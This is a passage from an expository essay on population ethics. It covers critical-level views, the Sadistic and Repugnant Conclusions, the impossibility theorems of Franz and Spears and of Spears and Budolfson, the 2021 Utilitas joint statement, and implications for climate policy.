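Blackorby and colleagues preferred to keep existence independence and accept the Sadistic Conclusion, and they asked critics to consider how it arises. On the critical-level view, replacing a million people at −100 with a million at level 1 is a huge improvement, from −110 million to −9 million. The larger population is worse only because it has 11.3 million more people at level 1, and anyone who believes in a critical level above 1 already thinks that adding them is bad. Bossert later made a similar point, which Franz and Spears (2020)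 quote in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*: the possible additions are "not very attractive to begin with".

This is a fair explanation, but it will satisfy only someone who already accepts the critical level. A critic can say that the extra people at level 1 are glad to be alive and harm nobody, and that any view on which adding enough of them is worse than mass torment must be mistaken.

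Their other reply is that the problem will rarely arise. If at least one available option has average welfare above c, the ordinary and restricted views agree about which option is best, so neither requires us to choose a world of misery over a world of good lives. That is true of whole worlds, but it doesn't help with additions to an existing population. Suppose a million people live at level 100 and we have to add either one person at −10 or 100 people at level 5. Average welfare stays close to 100 either way, yet both views favour adding the person at −10.

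The claim about whole worlds is the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. Critical-level theorists who accept the claim about additions must accept this one too, because they accept existence independence. If adding a miserable person to some population is better than adding a crowd of people with good lives, the ranking must stay the same when the existing population is removed, since that population is the same in both options. An average utilitarian can say that barely good lives make an excellent world worse but are fine on their own. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson can't say this, because existence independence is their best argument for their view.

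### Where to set the critical level

With c at 10, a life at level 11 contributes 1, so 91 million people at level 11 are better than a million at level 100. Whether this is repugnant depends on how good a life at level 11 is. If it seems too drab, we can raise c to 50. A population then needs lives above 50 to be better than the million at level 100. For example, 51 million people at level 51 would be better, which sounds much less objectionable.

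But raising the critical level means that more good lives make a population worse. Lives at level 49 now do so, and 151 million of them are worse than a million people at −100. At level 1, 3.1 million people are now enough to be worse than that same million, down from 12.3 million. If we lower c to 1, 100 million people at level 2 are better than A. This is hard to distinguish from the original Repugnant Conclusion. These results support Thornley's argument in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* that no choice of critical level avoids both kinds of problem.

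In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome puts zero at the level where adding a person is neither good nor bad for the world, so the critical level is zero by definition. If that level is 10 on the scale used so far, every number drops by 10, so lives at 100 become lives at 90 and lives at 1 become lives at −9. The value of a population is then the sum of everyone's welfare. This formula looks like total utilitarianism, but lives just above Broome's zero may be quite good, so it is much less disturbing that enough of them can outweigh A.

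Changing the scale doesn't change the ranking, however. Adding the 12.3 million people is still worse than adding the million in torment, although both groups now have negative numbers. Broome's scale avoids the Sadistic Conclusion only if no other scale makes sense, because otherwise we can still say that the 12.3 million have good lives. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson define zero without mentioning the value of populations. On their definition, a neutral life is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. As long as a life can be better than that and still fall below the critical level, we can state the Sadistic Conclusion, and the critical-level view implies it.

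### What giving up mere addition leads to

Franz and Spears prove that almost any ranking that violates mere addition implies the Sadistic Conclusion, as critical-level views do. They assume that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, that it ranks an outcome higher if someone gains and nobody loses, and that it satisfies a condition they call Consistent Expansion. This condition says that if adding some people at a certain welfare level makes a population worse, adding some larger number at that level makes it worse still.

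To prove this, suppose that adding one person with positive welfare makes a population worse. Adding one person at zero must then be even worse, and by Consistent Expansion, adding some larger number of people at zero is worse still. Since the ranking is continuous, we can change the added people's welfare slightly without changing the order. Adding one person slightly below zero is then still better than adding the larger number slightly above it. For example, if c is 10, one person at zero contributes −10 and two contribute −20. Lowering the one to −1 and raising the two to 1 changes the contributions to −11 and −18.

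Conversely, a ranking that satisfies mere addition avoids the Sadistic Conclusion as long as adding people with bad lives never improves a population. Maximin shows why Consistent Expansion is needed, because it violates mere addition without implying the Sadistic Conclusion. If everyone lives at level 100, adding one person at level 5 makes the population worse by lowering the minimum, but adding more people at level 5 after that doesn't make it any worse.

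Franz and Spears suggest that their result may increase the pressure to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. It can also be read as making the Sadistic Conclusion easier to accept. Philosophers have usually treated the Sadistic Conclusion as a worse problem than violating mere addition. But if violating mere addition nearly always implies the Sadistic Conclusion, someone with good reason to reject mere addition should expect that conclusion and may not see it as a new objection. If adding good lives can make things worse, there is no obvious reason why adding a bad life must always be worse than adding any number of good ones.

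That reply works for additions but not for whole worlds. The Additive Impossibility Result replaces Weak Non-Sadism with the condition that some population of bad lives, taken as a whole world, is worse than any population of good lives. It assumes that small steps connect all welfare levels, that "better than" never runs in a circle, and that General Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority hold. It also assumes that adding enough excellent lives is always better than adding certain terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones. The theorem shows that no ranking meets all of these conditions.

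The conflict appears in a sequence of four populations. The first is a vast population of barely good lives. In the second, a minority of those lives are terrible and the rest are slightly better, which is an improvement if the majority is large enough. In the third, excellent lives replace the barely good lives and some of the terrible ones, which is another improvement. In the fourth, the excellent lives become terrible so that a much larger number of people whose lives are already terrible gain a little. That is an improvement too, but now everyone's life is terrible, and this population is supposed to be worse than the first.

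A critical-level view breaks this circle at the end, because it counts a large enough population of barely good lives as worse. Average utilitarianism satisfies the condition about whole worlds and breaks the circle elsewhere. If a large miserable population already exists, adding a vast number of barely good lives and some terrible ones can raise the average more than adding a small number of excellent lives. Critical-level theorists have to give up both mere addition and the condition about whole worlds, and the second is much harder to give up.

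Sakamoto's ranking avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion, but it violates existence independence, which is a serious problem. Suppose that one person in ancient history had a life worth avoiding. The geometric mean is then zero whatever we do now, so the ranking depends only on the capped term, which is always higher when the total is larger. Adding the people in Z is therefore better than adding the people in A if Z is large enough. The ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if nobody has ever had a bad or neutral life.

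Sakamoto proves that the impossibility returns if large enough gains to existing people can make up for adding one neutral life. If a ranking is continuous and avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, adding one neutral life must be exactly as good as adding a thousand. Gains that make up for one neutral life therefore make up for any number of them. If equality is also no worse than inequality with the same total, we can add an enormous number of neutral lives and spread the existing people's welfare evenly over everyone, leaving each person barely above zero, and the Repugnant Conclusion follows.

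### A range of critical levels

It may be a mistake to look for one exact critical level. On a critical-range view, one population is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every critical level within a range. If each population is better than the other at some level in the range, neither is better overall, and they are not equally good. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears 2024) derives views with a set of critical levels from general principles for choosing under risk with incomplete preferences, so such views need not be an ad hoc repair.

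Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10. Adding 100 people at level 5 is then better than adding one person at −10 if c is 0, but worse if c is 10. The view therefore doesn't rank the two additions, and it doesn't rank A against a very large Z either. We no longer have to say that Z is better than A or that adding the miserable person is better than adding the happy ones. This works only if the range starts at zero. If it ran from 5 to 10, adding enough people at level 1 would be worse than adding one person at −10 for every c in the range, and the Sadistic Conclusion would return.

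Thornley objects that adding enough blank lives, which have nothing good or bad in them, can then prevent any gain from counting as an improvement. Suppose that the million people in A each move from 100 to 101, and that 200,000 people with blank lives also come into existence. The change is worth +1 million with c at 0 and −1 million with c at 10. On this view it is therefore not an improvement, even though a million people are better off and nobody is worse off. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

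A range also does little about the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. The population of 12.3 million people at level 1 is no longer worse than the population of one million at −100, but it is not better either.

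## Whether every plausible theory has repugnant implications

Critical-level theorists accept the Sadistic Conclusion to avoid the Repugnant one. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that every plausible theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion in some form. If they are right, the Repugnant Conclusion gives us no reason to prefer one plausible theory to another.

### Adding people to an unaffected population

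Parfit compared two whole populations, A and Z, with no members in common. Real choices always leave some lives unaffected, if only those of the dead. Spears and Budolfson therefore widen the definition. On their version, a theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion if, for any group of excellent lives and any positive welfare level, however low, there is some unaffected population to which adding enough lives at that level would be better than adding the excellent lives. The unaffected population can be empty, so Parfit's cases still count.

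In one example, ten people live at level −10 whatever we choose, and we can add either ten people at level 9 or 10,000 people at level 0.000001. Adding the ten brings total welfare to −10 and the average to −0.5. Adding the 10,000 brings the total only to −99.99, but the average rises to about −0.01 because the total is divided among many more people. Total utilitarianism therefore favours adding the ten good lives, while average utilitarianism favours adding the 10,000 lives barely worth living. Average utilitarianism would still favour the larger group if its members lived at exactly zero, and 191 such people would be enough.

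This reverses the usual contrast between the two theories. Bill Anglin had already pointed out in 1977 that the average view sometimes leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and Arrhenius later extended the point to Ng's theory. Spears and Budolfson add terrible lives to the worse option and prove a much more general result.

### The theorem

Their first theorem applies to any complete and transitive ranking that treats people impartially and meets two further conditions. One, which they call Aggregation, requires a small group's effect on the ranking to fade as the rest of the population grows. Specifically, if we add a fixed group to a large enough crowd at one welfare level, the combined population is worse than one of the same size in which everyone is slightly above that level, and better than one in which everyone is slightly below it.

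The other condition concerns positive lives, and a ranking can meet it in either of two ways. It can rank a larger, perfectly equal population above a smaller one whenever both have positive welfare and the larger has more. Or it can rank any perfectly equal population with positive welfare above any perfectly equal population with negative welfare. Any ranking that meets all these conditions implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion for some unaffected population.

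The proof uses Aggregation twice. Suppose the choice is between adding a million people at level 100 and adding a million people at −100 along with a large number at level 1. Suppose also that the unaffected population is at level 0.5. If that population is large enough, adding the million people at level 100 is worse than having the same total number of people all at 0.6. For average utilitarianism, an unaffected population of a billion is large enough, since adding the million people raises the average only to 0.5994.

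If we instead add the terrible lives and enough barely good lives at level 1, the people at level 1 become the crowd, and the effect of the billion at 0.5 and the million at −100 fades. The result is then better than the same number of people all at 0.9. On the average view, 5.1 billion people at level 1 are enough. A larger equal population at 0.9 is better than a smaller one at 0.6, so adding the terrible lives and the barely good lives is better than adding the excellent lives. Nobody in the unaffected population has a bad life. For rankings that meet only the second condition on positive lives, the crowd in the proof is slightly below zero.

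Total, average and variable-value utilitarianism all meet the conditions, as do many versions that favour equality or the worse off. Budolfson and Spears (2022) explain the result informally in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*. Under Aggregation, numbers always matter to some extent, but a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must imply that they effectively stop mattering beyond some point.

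### Theories that escape the theorem

Critical-level views satisfy Aggregation but neither of the conditions on positive lives. With a critical level of 10, a hundred people at level 9 have a value of −100 and ten people at level 1 have a value of −90, so the smaller and worse-off population is better. But these views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion even on the wider definition, because adding people at level 100 is always an improvement and adding people at level 1 never is, whoever else exists.

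Maximin escapes because one badly off person can determine how it ranks a population of any size. Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber's rank-discounted utilitarianism escapes for a similar reason. It orders people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person before. If the fraction is nine tenths, the worst-off person has at least a tenth of all the weight, however many others there are. One person at −100 in a crowd at level 100, however large, makes the population no better than one where everyone is at about 80.

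To include these theories, Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again. In their Extended Very Repugnant Conclusion, the tiny benefits that outweigh the terrible lives can go to people who already exist, with at most one benefit per person. On a critical-level view with the level at 10, creating a million people at level 100 adds 90 million, while creating a million people at −100 subtracts 110 million. The second option is better if it also raises 201 million existing people by one point each. Under maximin, a single benefit is enough, so it is better to create a million people at −100 and raise one existing person from −101 to −100 than to create a million people at level 100 and leave that person at −101.

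Their second result, Proposition 1, shows that every complete, transitive, impartial and continuous ranking implies this extended conclusion if it also favours changes that benefit some people and harm nobody, and satisfies half of Aggregation. Under that half, a fixed group plus a large enough crowd is worse than the same total number of people all slightly better off than the crowd. Spears and Budolfson know of no theory defended in population economics that avoids the extended conclusion.

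Carlson's pairs of numbers fall outside both results because they violate even the half of Aggregation that Proposition 1 needs. On Carlson's ranking, one excellent life plus a crowd of barely good ones is better than the same total number of barely good lives all slightly above the crowd's level, however large the crowd is. Budolfson and Spears reply that theories of this kind have repugnant implications of their own. If opera is a higher good, one more minute of it for one person could outweigh everyone else getting lifelong intestinal pain instead of a lifelong supply of Muzak and potatoes. This example doesn't quite fit Carlson's ranking, because a slight gain never changes the first number and terrible lives make it negative. But the ranking does have a milder implication, that lifting one person from a barely good life to an excellent one outweighs any number of people falling from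 the top of the barely good range to the bottom. Many people would find that hard to accept, though it is less shocking than the opera example.

### Are the new cases as repugnant as Parfit's?

Spears and Budolfson argue that if implying Parfit's original conclusion is enough to disqualify a theory, then implying the same conclusion with unaffected people must be enough too. But that would disqualify nearly every theory, and they don't believe that every theory is unacceptable. They infer that implying the original conclusion doesn't disqualify a theory. They make this argument without claiming that any of these implications is really repugnant.

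One reason they give for the conditional is that the dead seem irrelevant to whether we should create excellent lives or drab ones. This is persuasive about the choice itself. Someone who is appalled when a theory ranks 10,000 nearly blank lives above ten good ones should be just as appalled after learning that ten miserable people exist elsewhere.

But the two theories choose for different reasons. Total utilitarianism prefers Z because small amounts of welfare add up, which is what Parfit's opponents and defenders argue about. In the example with ten people at −10, the small amounts don't matter much to the average view, since lives at zero would do just as well. It favours adding the 10,000 because they raise the average, though they do nothing to help the ten who are suffering. That is a terrible reason, but the problem looks more like the one behind the old objection that Euclid's welfare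 should not affect a parent's choice than like the Repugnant Conclusion. Spears has pressed this objection too, with Tarsney and Geruso. Their *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* criticises a theory that adds up the average welfare of each generation, because on that theory the value of an extra life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant.

Spears and Budolfson also point out that, given existence independence, the original and wider conclusions are equivalent. But anyone who accepts existence independence must reject the average and variable-value theories. Total utilitarianism implies both conclusions, while a critical-level view with a positive level implies neither. The Repugnant Conclusion therefore still separates Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's critical-level theory from total utilitarianism, and the first theorem gives them no reason to change their minds.

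The case against them has to rest on the extended conclusion, which changes the subject. The 201 million people who gain a point each could already be living at level 100, so nothing in the example requires drab lives to replace excellent ones, which is what Parfit objected to in Z. The example is about whether many tiny benefits can make up for a few people's agony, a question that also arises when the number of people is fixed. Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden showed that theories for fixed populations face a similar dilemma between adding up tiny changes and ignoring them.

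It also matters who receives the benefits. Suppose a billion people are in torment at −101, and we can relieve each of them slightly by creating another million people at −100. Defenders of theories on which happiness can never make up for suffering say that this is less repugnant than creating the same torment to produce additional mild pleasure. Under Spears and Budolfson's definition, both are instances of the extended conclusion.

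Their results establish that every familiar theory has some implication that most people would find appalling, and that avoiding Parfit's original case is less of an achievement than philosophers had thought. But they go too far in saying that the Repugnant Conclusion gives no theoretical guidance because it doesn't discriminate between theories. Their definitions test only whether a theory has at least one repugnant case, and theories can differ in how many they have and how bad those cases are. Total utilitarianism ranks Z above A whoever else exists, while average utilitarianism gives the corresponding ranking only when the unaffected population is badly off enough. But the average view sometimes ranks blank lives above excellent ones, which total utilitarianism never does. Someone could reasonably count all of these implications against the theories and still think that some are worse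 than others.

### The statement by 29 authors

In April 2021 Spears, Budolfson and 27 other economists and philosophers published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*. The signatories include Tännsjö, Broome and Ng. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agree that:

- implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate;
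- the fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent;
- other properties of a theory matter too and may be decisive.

The signatories neither endorse nor oppose the Repugnant Conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy. They leave open whether the conclusion is well defined and whether avoiding it is desirable. A critical-level theorist could therefore sign and still consider the Repugnant Conclusion a serious objection to total utilitarianism.

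The signatories disagree about why the three claims are true. Each accepts at least one of the statement's arguments, and some reject others. Some think the intuition against Z is unreliable, for the reasons Huemer and Tännsjö gave. Others think the impossibility theorems are strong arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, or rely on the cases with unaffected people.

Another argument is that "a life worth living" may mean nothing until we have a complete ranking of populations, in which case we can't use the phrase to test rankings. A further argument comes from theories that evaluate outcomes by how they affect particular people. If A and Z contain different people, and nobody in Z could have a life better than one barely worth living, then nobody in Z has a complaint, and such a theory may give us no reason to prefer A.

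Finally, some signatories care more about realistic cases than about populations of unlimited size. They point out that this focus could support a critical level, since someone might accept existence independence, find mere addition implausible in ordinary cases, and adopt a critical-level view without considering Z. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's defence would then not depend on rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion.

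Some of these arguments conflict. If the Repugnant Conclusion has no clear meaning, the impossibility theorems can't be strong arguments that it is true. The agreement is therefore limited to the three claims, and the first is weak enough to be hard to deny. Few philosophers would reject a theory over one bad implication if every rival were worse.

The statement also cites a remark from a late paper of Parfit's, published in 2017, in which he returned to a principle he had rejected because it led to the Repugnant Conclusion. He now called rejecting it a mistake, on the ground that an implausible conclusion is not reason enough to dismiss a strong argument. Parfit had changed his mind about method, but he was still trying to escape the Repugnant Conclusion, and Zuber and colleagues accept that he might never have agreed with their three claims. His remark means that an opponent of Z has to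 find a fault in the arguments for it, as he had tried to do when he rejected the levelling step.

The Rutgers Center for Population-Level Bioethics, where Budolfson worked, reported that the statement had become the most downloaded paper in *Utilitas*. Some readers objected that it offered 29 names instead of a new argument, and that nobody had asked how many equally distinguished people disagreed. Spears replied that the statement's first claim is a substantive position in population ethics. He added that joint statements about method are common in other fields, and that economists and philosophers have worked together on population ethics from the start.

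The statement mostly summarises arguments that its authors had made elsewhere, and a self-selected group's agreement doesn't show what most specialists think. But it does show that not everyone in the field accepts avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as a requirement, although many papers had treated it as one. Sakamoto cites the statement, takes no side on whether a theory should avoid the conclusion, and studies whether it is possible to do so.

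### How much the theories disagree in practice

Unaffected people also make the theories agree more closely in real decisions. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that, as the unaffected population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average welfare. Variable-value theories that approach the average view in large populations do the same. If the unaffected population's average welfare is close to zero, all these theories come close to total utilitarianism.

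Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people at level 1 and a choice between raising them all to level 2 and creating new people at level 1.5. If nobody else ever exists, the first option is better on the average view however many people the second would create, because the first raises the average to 2 and the second leaves it below 1.5. Now suppose there are also a trillion unaffected lives with an average level of zero. Creating seven billion new people is then better on the average view, as it is for a total utilitarian.

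A population of a trillion is realistic if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas point out that the Earth has trillions of vertebrates at any one time, and quintillions of insects and other animals. If we include them, what the average view implies depends on how well these animals live, which nobody knows. If their average welfare is well above zero, the average view behaves like a critical-level view with a high critical level, and may count creating some people as bad when total utilitarianism counts it as good.

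Budolfson and Spears make a similar argument using human history. If future people will live better than past people did, then having more future people could be an improvement on the average view even if each is slightly worse off. For example, suppose that 100 billion people have lived at level 10 and that 10 billion more will live at level 50. The average is then 13.6. If 20 billion will live at level 48 instead, the average rises to 16.3. The larger population is also better under total utilitarianism and under a critical-level view with c at 10. With c at 47, however, the 10 billion contribute 30 billion and the 20 billion contribute only 20 billion, so the smaller population is better. Whether these views agree on a policy can therefore depend on the critical level.

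Climate policy is the main test case, because Broome and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change worried that we can't choose a policy without first settling population ethics. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, reply that the theories may all recommend the same policy. Climate change probably lowers both average welfare and the number of future people. If the harm to average welfare already justifies cutting emissions as fast as is politically possible, a total utilitarian who also counts the lost lives would recommend the same cuts. Budolfson and Spears cite calculations of the best carbon tax under average and total utilitarianism, and either tax would cut emissions more than governments are doing now.

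They add that policies to reduce population growth would do little to cut emissions in time. Even if birth and death rates everywhere moved immediately to the levels that eventually keep a population stable, there would be about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion, and emissions would be only about 10 per cent lower. For cases where theories might still rank policies differently, Budolfson and Spears suggest scoring each policy by nᵅ(u − c), where n is the number of people, u is their average welfare (adjusted for inequality if we like) and c is the critical level. When c is 0, setting α at 0 gives the average view and setting it at 1 gives the total view. Values of α in between give compromises. If one policy scores best across the whole range, we can choose it without first choosing a theory.

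This works well when one option is best on every theory, but theories that rank the same option first can still differ on how much better it is. Budolfson and Spears allow that 90 per cent decarbonisation might be much worse than 100 per cent on total utilitarianism but only a little worse on the average view. The size of the difference matters when the last 10 per cent competes with hospitals or schools for money.

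Arrhenius and colleagues also argue that the impossibility theorems may not matter for policy, because a ranking can satisfy all the conditions if they apply only to populations of a realistic size. Someone who thinks the population must double at each step from level 100 down to level 1 can reasonably say that a large enough Z will never be an option. A limit on population size helps total utilitarians much less, because they prefer Z once it has more than 100 million people at level 1, which is fewer than live in Japan.
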